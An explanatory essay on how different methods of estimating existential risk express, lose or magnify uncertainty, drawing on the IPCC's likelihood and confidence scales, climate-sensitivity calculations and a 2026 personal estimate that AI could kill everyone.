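# Uncertainty and bias in estimates of existential risk: what different estimation methods reveal, lose or magnify

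## What it means to be uncertain about a probability, and three tests for a method

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a collapse that permanently destroys its prospects. Philosophers, physicists, economists and risk analysts have published estimates of its probability since at least the early 1990s, and these estimates vary widely. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) collect examples that range from a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an extinction-level asteroid impact to the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving this century. Other estimates concern a global catastrophe, a lesser disaster for which each study has to set its own threshold. A common threshold is the death of 10% of all people within five years.

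People want these numbers for different reasons. An insurer needs an accurate figure, while an official choosing between two threats may only need to know which is more likely. According to Rowe and Beard, the economist Nicholas Stern produced one of the most widely cited estimates of extinction risk to justify a discount rate, the rate at which an economic calculation reduces the value of future benefits.

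People estimate existential risk using personal judgement, surveys, chains of multiplied probabilities, forecasting tournaments, expert panels, causal models and, since 2026, groups of language models. Many publish a point estimate, a single number such as 5% with no range around it. Readers cannot tell from that number alone whether it is based on a century of measurements or an afternoon of thought.

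### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Frequentists define a probability as the share of cases in which an event occurs when the same conditions recur many times. Someone who knows how many of a million similar houses burned down last year can estimate the probability that such a house will burn down in a year. Human extinction has never happened and would leave no one to record it, so nobody can estimate its probability this way.

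Researchers can still count related events, such as asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and occasions when nuclear war came close. But as Rowe and Beard point out, no record connects those events to extinction, so assessors have to judge that link themselves. The counts can also mislead. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4% per year. There would be about a two in three chance that a hundred years of data contained no strike, and an analyst who relied on that record would underestimate the risk. The risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends counting near misses as well. This helps, but someone must still judge how close an event has to come to count as a near miss.

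Small samples can also suggest a regularity that does not exist. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, roughly 22 years apart. Seismologists expected the next in 1988, but it came in 2004. Conditions also change, and air travel, megacities and factory farming may make past pandemics a poor guide to future ones.

Humanity's past cannot include an event that wiped humanity out, however probable such an event was, because nobody would be left to observe it. Researchers call this gap in the record the anthropic shadow. It bears on a popular argument that natural hazards pose little danger because humanity has survived them for so long. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, finds flaws in that argument and concludes that the natural risk may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found.

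Most scholars of existential risk therefore use the other main account of probability, the Bayesian one, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. The assessor starts with a prior, a belief held before considering the evidence, and updates it by a fixed mathematical rule as evidence arrives. In most sciences the choice of prior matters little because there is enough data to outweigh it. Data on existential risk are sparse, so two careful people with different priors may look at the same evidence and still disagree widely. They also cannot settle the disagreement by waiting for the outcome. Outsiders can examine an assessor's reasoning and evidence, and whether the assessor's stated confidence fits them.

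### A probability and the confidence behind it

Confidence here means how well the evidence supports a probability, not how high the probability is. Kutej and Rass (2026) make the same distinction in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that began with about 370 publications. In their terms, risk concerns consequences and their likelihood, while uncertainty concerns confidence in those estimates. They find that many established risk assessment methods fail to separate the two because they reduce uncertainty to a single probability, which shows neither the possible range nor the assumptions.

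A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that in one world everyone knows the risk of catastrophe to be exactly 5.05% per period. In another, the risk is either 0.1% or 10% per period, it stays the same throughout, and nobody has any reason to favour one value over the other. The average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so for a single period the two worlds call for the same point estimate. Over ten periods they come apart:

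- Known risk: (1 − 0.0505)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
- Uncertain risk: ½ × (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ + ½ × (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.35 ≈ 0.67

| | Known risk | Uncertain risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the first period | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| Chance of surviving ten periods | 60% | 67% |
| Estimated risk in the eleventh period, after ten safe ones | 5.05% | 2.7% |
| Ten-period survival once research settles the rate | 60% | 99% or 35% |

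The gap arises because survival is evidence about the size of the risk. Ten safe periods are much more likely if the risk is 0.1% than if it is 10%, so an assessor who has lived through them should now give the lower value a probability of about 74%. When the risk is known, ten safe periods are luck and don't change the estimate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, derived the same pattern for dangers in general, showing that when a hazard is constant but its size is unknown, the effective hazard falls with time.

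Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove a more general result for safety-critical systems such as aircraft software. An engineer who treats the average failure rate as the true one always understates the chance of long-run survival. For a given average, a wider spread of possible rates (in a sense they define exactly) makes survival more likely, which they describe in their subtitle as "the paradoxical advantages of uncertainty".

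However, this result holds only if the average stays fixed, and new doubt often changes it. An assessor who was sure the risk was 0.1% per period, and then comes to think 10% equally likely, must lower the estimated chance of surviving ten periods from 99% to 67%. The result also concerns a system with only one uncertain rate. Strigini and Wright give examples of systems with several independently failing parts where it is false, so it does not necessarily hold for risk estimates with many steps.

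The last row of the table matters most for anyone deciding what to study. Research can change the 60% survival estimate only by changing the danger itself, because the only remaining uncertainty is chance. In the uncertain world, a decisive study would move the estimate to either 99% or 35%, which would justify very different policies. Specialists call the irreducible uncertainty due to chance aleatory, and the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic. The figure "5.05%" alone doesn't show an audience which kind of uncertainty they face.

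One way to show the difference is to report second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself, usually as a range or a distribution over several possible probabilities. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate by the risk analyst Anthony Barrett and colleagues, who put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. That is between one war in 100,000 years and one in about 14. Readers often misinterpret such a range, either by taking its middle or one of its ends as the actual prediction, or by concluding that a risk about which experts know so little can be ignored. Rowe and Beard argue for the opposite response, and the arithmetic favours them, because even a modest chance that the true figure is near 7% would add more to the overall probability than everything in the lower part of the range.

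A range can be no more reliable than the model that produced it. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a model, such as the rate at which laboratory workers become infected. Structural uncertainty concerns whether the model has the right parts and connects them correctly. An analyst can vary every input carefully and still miss the danger if the model leaves out the way the catastrophe would happen. Kutej and Rass distinguish a further condition, ignorance, in which relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown and no one can specify a meaningful range.

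Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about a fifth occur. Epistemic bias is a systematic error in judgement, or in the choice of evidence or judges. Unlike random error, it is not removed by averaging more estimates of the same kind. If everyone on a panel has read the same books and joined the field for the same reasons, adding ten more such people will make the average more stable but will not correct the biases they share. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that bias can enter before anyone makes an estimate. They say that abstract definitions and tools in existential risk research often mask moral and empirical assumptions, which then shape the risks that researchers study and the policies they recommend.

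### Three questions to ask of a method

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, complained that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. They assessed seven candidates, ranging from asking people for a number to computer models of many possible worlds. One of the seven, evidential reasoning, lets an assessor record missing knowledge directly by leaving part of the probability unassigned, which an ordinary probability does not allow. For example, an assessor might hold that a piece of evidence gives a 30% probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% probability that it does not, and commit the other 60% to neither.

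Tonn and Stiefel judged the seven methods by the effort they demand, their transparency, their credibility with academics and policymakers, their accuracy in other fields and several further criteria. None of these criteria explicitly covers how a method deals with uncertainty. Beard, Rowe and Fox, then at or associated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made it one of their four criteria. Their review covers 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and deliberately includes extinction, the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes commonly associated with either. Of the 66 sources they count, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on the danger from artificial intelligence did so.

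Their four criteria are rigour (whether a method makes good use of scarce evidence), uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group can apply it) and utility (whether the results help with policy and communication). Under uncertainty they ask three things, which work as tests for any method:

1. Does the method give its user a way to state how confident the estimate is?
2. Does applying it systematically ignore or compound uncertainty on the way to the final number?
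3. Does it help to identify and overcome epistemic bias?

A method can fail the second test by dropping uncertainty or by inflating it. An analyst who projects a historical rate forward as though nothing had changed drops uncertainty. One who combines two ranges by multiplying their upper ends together and their lower ends together inflates it. If each quantity has a 5% chance of lying above its range, and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 0.25%, so the combined range is far wider than a 90% range should be. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its range many thousands of times and records the spread of the results.

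Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on a four-point scale from Very Low to High. The table gives their ratings for uncertainty, as reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. An asterisk marks a rating they were less confident in.

| Method | How it produces a number | Uncertainty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subjective opinion | One person weighs the matter and gives a figure | Very Low |
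| Analytical approaches | A general argument, such as the doomsday argument, gives a figure without evidence about any particular hazard | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Past events, or a simple formula based on them, give a rate | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram traces a failure back through "and" and "or" steps to its causes | Low |
| Aggregated opinion surveys | Many people answer, and the surveyor takes an average, usually the median | Low |
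| Weighted aggregation | As above, with more weight for people who have judged better on other questions | Low |
| Prediction markets | People trade on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Experts receive training or exchange reasons, and may revise their answers | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | A diagram gives each event a probability that depends on the events leading to it | High |
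| Adapted large-scale models | Specialists alter an existing model, for instance of the climate, to cover extreme outcomes | High |

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal, and it reflects the views of a few evaluators who did not always agree. It also gives each method a single rating across all three tests, which hides where the method is weak. Individual opinion, for example, is rated Very Low, though it could do quite well on the first test because a person can give a range instead of a number. The low rating comes mainly from the third test, since a person judging alone has little protection from overconfidence or from favouring evidence that suits them, and attaching their name to a figure makes this worse.

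The doomsday argument also ended up at the bottom, but for a different reason. It treats a person's place in the order of all human births as a random draw. There is then a 95% chance that this person is not among the first 5% of humans, and so a 95% chance that the total number of humans ever born will be less than twenty times the number born so far. Authors have derived anything from a chance below 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it does not survive the next century, depending on the version of the argument, how they count humans and how the risk spreads over time. They seldom published several calculations side by side, which would have shown this sensitivity. Beard and colleagues still see some use for such arguments as a source of priors.

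Among the methods rated Low, surveys can improve on individual opinion when respondents judge independently and their errors cancel out. Respondents who belong to one close-knit community, or who fill in the form at the same conference, do not meet that condition. Multiplying the median answer to "how likely is X?" by the median answer to "how likely is extinction if X happens?" may also give a result far from the median answer to "how likely is extinction from X?". Weighting people by past accuracy helps only if skill on questions with known answers carries over to unprecedented events, and Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out whether it does. Prediction markets are hard to use here because someone who correctly bets on human extinction can never collect the winnings.

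The High ratings need the most caution. Bayesian networks handle links between causes that fault trees miss, such as a single power failure that disables two safeguards, and users can update them as information arrives. But at the time of the review nobody had applied one directly to existential risk, so the rating reflects potential rather than demonstrated use. Beard and colleagues add that when evidence is sparse, the modeller's choice of priors can significantly affect the result. Adapted large-scale models had been applied to pandemics, climate and asteroids, but their builders mostly did not design them for catastrophes. A catastrophic result therefore appears as an outlier, and experts dispute whether it signals a danger or a failure of the model. Careful treatment of the inputs does not settle that dispute, because the uncertainty is about the structure of the model.

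Enhanced solicitation, also known as expert elicitation, uses formal procedures to obtain probabilities from specialists. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again. Such procedures can expose disagreements and weak arguments. They can also produce conformity or push a group towards its extremes, and any bias in the choice of experts carries over into the results. Beard and colleagues cite an elicitation on sea-level rise whose organisers found the experts "exceedingly uncertain" about the key question. They count this finding in the technique's favour because people in the field tend to overstate their confidence, though many quantitative researchers would see it as a failure.

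The ratings also describe what a method makes possible, which is often much more than its users do. Most of the ten methods provide some way to express uncertainty, but Beard and colleagues found that researchers very often ignored it or gave it only token attention, although using it would have taken little extra work. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to give reliable estimates of how unsure they are. Few people who published personal estimates reported any such training or said how uncertain they were. They tended to give a precise number accompanied by vague language.

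Beard and colleagues offer a reputational explanation. An author who admits uncertainty looks less credible, and one who lays out the reasoning gives critics something to attack. They did not study researchers' motives, but some cases in their review fit the explanation. The engineer Martin Hellman openly selected his evidence on nuclear war to avoid seeming "alarmist". When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they declined to be quoted because they thought even discussing it put their reputations at risk. If the explanation is right, better methods alone will not produce franker estimates. Beard and colleagues point instead to the UN climate panel's practice of reporting probability and confidence in separate terms.

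### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, welcomed the review and extended it in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He began with severity. The probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds a minimum level of harm, and studies set that minimum differently: Beard and colleagues place it at the collapse of civilisation, others at extinction. For nuclear war the calculation therefore has two factors:

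P(existential catastrophe from nuclear war) = P(war) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given war)

Estimating the first factor requires analysing crises, accidents and decisions to launch. The second depends on how well survivors would cope, which is a different subject with different experts. An estimate can therefore combine careful analysis of one factor with a casual guess at the other. Nobody knows how much destruction would make a collapse permanent, so two published figures for "existential risk" may differ only because they use different thresholds.

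Baum also noticed that the methods rated as producing better results tend to be harder to use. Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation, the three best performers overall, all score Low or Very Low for accessibility. Weighted aggregation is one exception, since it is hard to use and also rates poorly on uncertainty and utility. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of quick estimates, whose flaws are easy to overlook. Baum adds that analysts need not always produce a number. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from its final figure.

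Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argued that the field was far from having to choose between them and could easily improve on both. They also noted that a term such as "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgement as well as describe an event, and that the context of a probability claim affects which kind of claim is appropriate.

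Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the methods. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining them by showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected in their original review that this would blend quite different perspectives into one, lose what each had to offer and introduce new bias. They preferred that researchers choose the method that suits their circumstances and apply it well.

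## How the UN climate panel states probability and confidence separately

Beard and colleagues recommend the reporting practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports, and readers could not compare chapters if each team used words such as "likely" differently. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) therefore gave all authors two scales in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, and the confidence scale describes how well the evidence supports a finding.

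### The two scales

Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies have a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), but they assign different ranges to the same terms.

| Term (US wording in brackets where it differs) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (almost certain) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
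| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (roughly even chance) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (almost no chance) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's probability ranges overlap, so a "very likely" outcome is also "likely". An event with a 60% probability is "likely" in a US intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report.

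Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose one, authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Several independent lines of good, consistent evidence usually count as robust. Better evidence and more agreement justify more confidence, but no formula converts the grades into a level, and authors must explain their judgement in the text. Earlier IPCC guidance had defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped such numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

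What authors may report depends on how much they know:

| What authors know about a quantity | What they report |
|---|---|
| Little, because the processes are poorly understood or nobody can measure them | The grades for evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it will rise or fall, or its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two grades |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
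| A probability or a full distribution | That probability or distribution, which should have high or very high confidence behind it |

When a finding includes a probability and the confidence is high or very high, authors may leave the confidence out. Readers who don't know this convention can easily miss that the omission implies at least high confidence. Authors are also not allowed to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

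Under these rules, many catastrophic outcomes will get no numerical probability, because little is known about the processes behind them. This makes such risks harder to compare. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails of distributions, where the improbable extremes lie, and to quantify them where they can. Stoerk, Wagner and Ward, in *Recommendations for Improving the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainty by the IPCC*, later urged the panel to pay more attention to decisions under risk, uncertainty and ambiguity.

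In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn of bias within author teams, which tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to figures from earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the group discusses the question. They add that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty.

The panel appears to have kept this guidance for its seventh assessment, which began in 2023. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for two workshops that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Critics have called for changes, and Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes complaints that the framework was applied inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales are still unclear. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, examine how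 to apply the guidance to evidence about climate policies in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*.

One possible model is GRADE, a framework that medical reviewers use to judge how certain a body of evidence is. They check for five weaknesses: biased studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and journals publishing only some kinds of result. A similar checklist would make it easier for a second team to repeat an IPCC confidence judgement.

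### A bare figure rewritten

Take Martin Rees's view that our civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving this century. An IPCC author could not turn this into "about as likely as not", because the processes involved are too poorly understood to support a likelihood. The author might write this instead:

> Nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes could end our present civilisation this century (limited evidence, low agreement). The evidence does not support assigning a likelihood. Rees personally judges the probability to be at least 50%.

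The grades here are illustrative, and a real team would have to defend them. The reader now knows that the evidence is thin, that specialists disagree and that the number is one person's judgement. It is also clearer that Rees's figure concerns the end of our present civilisation, which might or might not be permanent, so it is not a probability of existential catastrophe.

An author could state the one-in-ten-million chance per year of an extinction-level asteroid impact with high confidence, because astronomers and geologists have counted asteroids and craters. The evidence that the impact would kill everyone is much weaker. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to grade conditional findings separately, so that finding would get its own grade.

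This example also shows that the likelihood scale is too coarse for very small probabilities. The term "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in ten million and one in a hundred, which is 100,000 times as large. Such differences matter a great deal for existential risks, so authors need to give the number as well as the term. The guidance allows this, and describes a probability range or a full distribution as preferable wherever there is enough information for one.

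### How readers interpret the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the official range, and "very unlikely" something more probable. Their answers also varied widely, partly with ideology and beliefs about climate change.

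*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term in each sentence. This change is easy to make, and it matters for rare catastrophes because a reader who interprets "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than intended will greatly overestimate the risk.

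The wording of a probability can also affect how much readers think scientists agree. The IPCC describes improbable outcomes with negative terms such as "unlikely", although "a small probability" could convey the same number. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, which found that people thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when they read the negative term. Agreement is part of the IPCC's confidence scale, so a term meant to convey only likelihood also changed readers' impression of confidence.

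ICD 203 requires US intelligence analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can write, "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because several independent sources support it." If both were in one sentence, a hurried reader might remember only "high" or only "unlikely". The IPCC has no such rule, and its authors often put both in one sentence.

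Even a separate statement of confidence can be unclear. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser point out that confidence can refer to the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, or the extent to which new information might change the judgement. These can differ, since experts may agree closely about a risk even when a single new measurement could greatly change their estimate.

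### Other ways to express confidence

The simplest alternative is a range, such as 1% to 15%. The assessor has to say how probable it is that the true value lies inside, since a 50% range and a 90% range with the same ends express different beliefs. A full distribution also shows which parts of the range are more plausible and how far the tail extends, but the assessor has to choose its shape, and readers may mistake a smooth curve for measured data.

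An assessor can also say how far new evidence might move the estimate. For example: "My estimate is 5%. I think there is a one in five chance that the planned study will raise it to 21%, and a four in five chance that it will lower it to 1%." Besides showing what the study might be worth, this allows a consistency check, because the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one:

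0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

Someone who expects the evidence to raise the estimate on average should already have raised it. The main weakness of this approach is that the assessor has to foresee the possible evidence. An unforeseen discovery could move the estimate much further.

An assessor who uses imprecise probabilities holds a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 20%, without saying which are more plausible. Unlike a second-order distribution, this set has no average that could serve as a point estimate. Kutej and Rass mention the approach but leave it out of their main classification because it only partly matches the methods commonly used in practical risk management.

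The main argument for imprecise probabilities is that weak evidence does not single out one number. The philosopher James Joyce defends this view in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). Suppose someone can bet on either a fair coin or an unprecedented political event they know almost nothing about, and has no preference between the bets. If they gave each outcome a probability of exactly 50%, adding a dollar to the prize for the political event should make them prefer that bet. Many people would still have no clear preference, which suggests that no single number describes what they believe.

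The main objection is that a set of probabilities can permit foolish decisions. Adam Elga makes this case in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other:

- Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true.
- Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected value of A in dollars is 15 − 25p, which is positive whenever p is below 60%. The expected value of B is 25p − 10, which is positive whenever p is above 40%. At least one bet therefore has a positive expected value whatever p is. But for someone whose set of probabilities runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at some of those probabilities and a negative one at others. Under a permissive rule, they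 may refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5 even though they knew both offers were coming.

Defenders can add a rule that people should judge the two bets together as a plan. Elga replies that whether to take B would then depend on what the person did about A, even when that choice doesn't affect what B is worth. His objection is about decisions, so people can still use a set of probabilities to report how little the evidence settles. A government that receives such a report needs a further rule to decide what to do.

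### What a "likely" range leaves out

Researchers who want the probability of an extreme outcome often adapt an existing model because building a new one is expensive. Beard and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. Some researchers rerun a specialist model to estimate the effects of a catastrophe, such as a modern equivalent of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Others correct a model's output where they think its assumptions are wrong. A third group uses only the uncertainty published by the original modellers and extends it to more extreme outcomes. Beard and colleagues are sceptical of concrete predictions based only on published uncertainty, and a well-known climate estimate illustrates the difficulty.

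Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2013 the IPCC rated it "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That rating leaves a probability of up to 34% that the true value is outside the range, without specifying how much of that probability is for values above 4.5°C. The panel also called a sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", meaning a probability of 0 to 10%.

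The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman wanted the probability of more than 6°C of warming, a level they considered catastrophic. This is a temperature threshold, so it does not tell anyone how many people would die. In *Climate Shock* (2015) they assumed that sensitivity follows a lognormal distribution, a curve that stays above zero and has a longer tail on the high side. They then calculated the eventual warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The pre-industrial level was about 280 ppm, so for a concentration C:

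warming = sensitivity × log₂(C ÷ 280)

At 700 ppm the logarithm is 1.32, so warming exceeds 6°C if sensitivity exceeds 6 ÷ 1.32, or about 4.5°C. Wagner and Weitzman put the probability of this at about 11%.

That figure depends heavily on the meaning of "likely". It is based on a 78% chance that sensitivity lies in the IPCC's range, halfway between the thresholds for "likely" (66%) and "very likely" (90%). The same calculation gives 17% at the lower threshold and 5% at the higher one.

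At 700 ppm, 6°C of warming would require a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, the upper end of the published range, so the shape of the curve makes little difference. At lower concentrations, the same warming would require a sensitivity far above the range, and the answer depends largely on the assumed shape. The table repeats the calculation with three curves, each with 78% of its probability between 1.5°C and 4.5°C and the rest split equally above and below that range.

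| Concentration | Sensitivity needed for 6°C of warming | Normal (bell) curve | Lognormal curve | Log-logistic curve, with a heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 8.8°C | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 550 ppm | 6.2°C | 0.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 700 ppm | 4.5°C | 10% | 11% | 11% |

All three curves are consistent with what the IPCC published in 2013, but at 450 ppm the highest estimate is about 8,000 times the lowest. There is a physical reason to expect a longer upper tail, because when feedbacks are already strong, a slight increase in their strength adds a lot more warming. This does not determine how long the tail should be.

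In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the "likely" range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and gave 3°C as its best estimate. If Wagner and Weitzman's calculation uses this range and again treats "likely" as 78%, the chance of exceeding 6°C at 700 ppm falls from 11% to 3%. But the panel also published a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, and a lognormal curve with 90% of its probability in that range gives 10%. The chance barely falls because the panel raised the bottom of the "likely" range as well as lowering the top, which moves the middle of the curve up from 2.6°C to 3.2°C. At 550 ppm the same curve lowers the chance more, from 2.7% to 0.8%.

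The 10% figure deserves more weight than the 3%, because it uses the published range that extends further into the tail. The curve behind the 3% has 90% of its probability between 2.3°C and 4.3°C, which is much narrower than the IPCC's "very likely" range. But the IPCC had only medium confidence in the 5°C upper end of that range, because it could not rule out higher values. The lognormal calculation does not include that warning in the final percentage.

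The greenhouse gas concentration is uncertain as well. IPCC chair Jim Skea said, according to the Pacific news service PINA, that the highest emissions in the previous generation of scenarios are no longer plausible, partly because of progress in clean energy. He added that the range of temperature responses may not narrow in the same way.

How much the tail matters depends on what policymakers want to guard against. *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) simulates some policymakers who plan for the expected sensitivity and others who plan for the 99th percentile, the value that sensitivity has a 1% chance of exceeding. The IPCC's two ranges do not include that percentile. It is 4.9°C on the lognormal curve based on the 2021 "likely" range and 6.0°C on the one based on the "very likely" range.

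## One researcher's figure: a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone

The easiest way to estimate an existential risk is for one person to think about it and name a number. Beard and colleagues rated this method Very Low for its handling of uncertainty. In September 2026, an estimate produced this way made headlines in several countries.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. He warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied in support. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet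 have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one.

News reports changed some of the details. Axios opened its story by saying the researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", which fits Coxon's post, but Hubinger's period runs until September 2036. Axios dates Hubinger's reply to the night of 8 September, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported from London, gives the 9th, probably because of the time difference. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

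Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, he did not spell out how AI would kill everyone. Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter that Wednesday calling for an international treaty on AI, according to the British radio station Gaydio.

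### The bare figure and the three tests

Hubinger did not say how confident he was in his estimate. "Earnestly" conveys sincerity, not strength of evidence, and ">10%" covers everything from 11% to near certainty. He might think that every reasonable line of argument leads to about 13%, or he might be averaging a large chance of a tiny risk with a small chance of a very high one. Someone giving a personal judgement can explain which. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton gave about the same number as Hubinger but also told his audience how little supports it.

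The second test is whether the method loses or magnifies uncertainty. Anyone estimating this risk needs a view on whether companies will build superintelligence by 2036, whether people would lose control of it, whether everyone would then die, and what governments will do in the meantime. Hubinger combined his views on such questions in his head, so nobody else can check how he did it. He also gave only a lower bound, so readers may remember "10%" even if his actual estimate is 15% or 50%.

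To check Hubinger's estimate for bias, others can examine one premise in his post, the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence. Comparing his figure with other people's helps less than it might, because the figures often refer to different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that insiders exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but that some mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Scribner's examples range from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credits Hubinger with naming a clear outcome, everyone dying, although Lambert himself considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

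### Biases in a single judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the view that AI could cause human extinction, collected the psychological research most relevant to estimates of existential risk in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He drew mostly on experiments about everyday quantities, many of which psychologists have since repeated or challenged.

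**Availability.** People tend to judge an event as more common when examples come to mind easily. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study compared such errors with the deaths reported in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The errors are well established, but the explanation is less certain. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser found that ease of recall predicted people's answers about as well as a rival theory, in which people shift all their estimates towards the average.

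People tend to judge an event as more likely when examples come to mind easily. This availability bias could raise an alignment researcher's estimate of extinction risk, because they spend every working day on examples of AI going wrong. It could also lower the estimate, because nobody can remember a human extinction. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains in which the largest recent flood seemed to set the upper limit on the losses people worried about.

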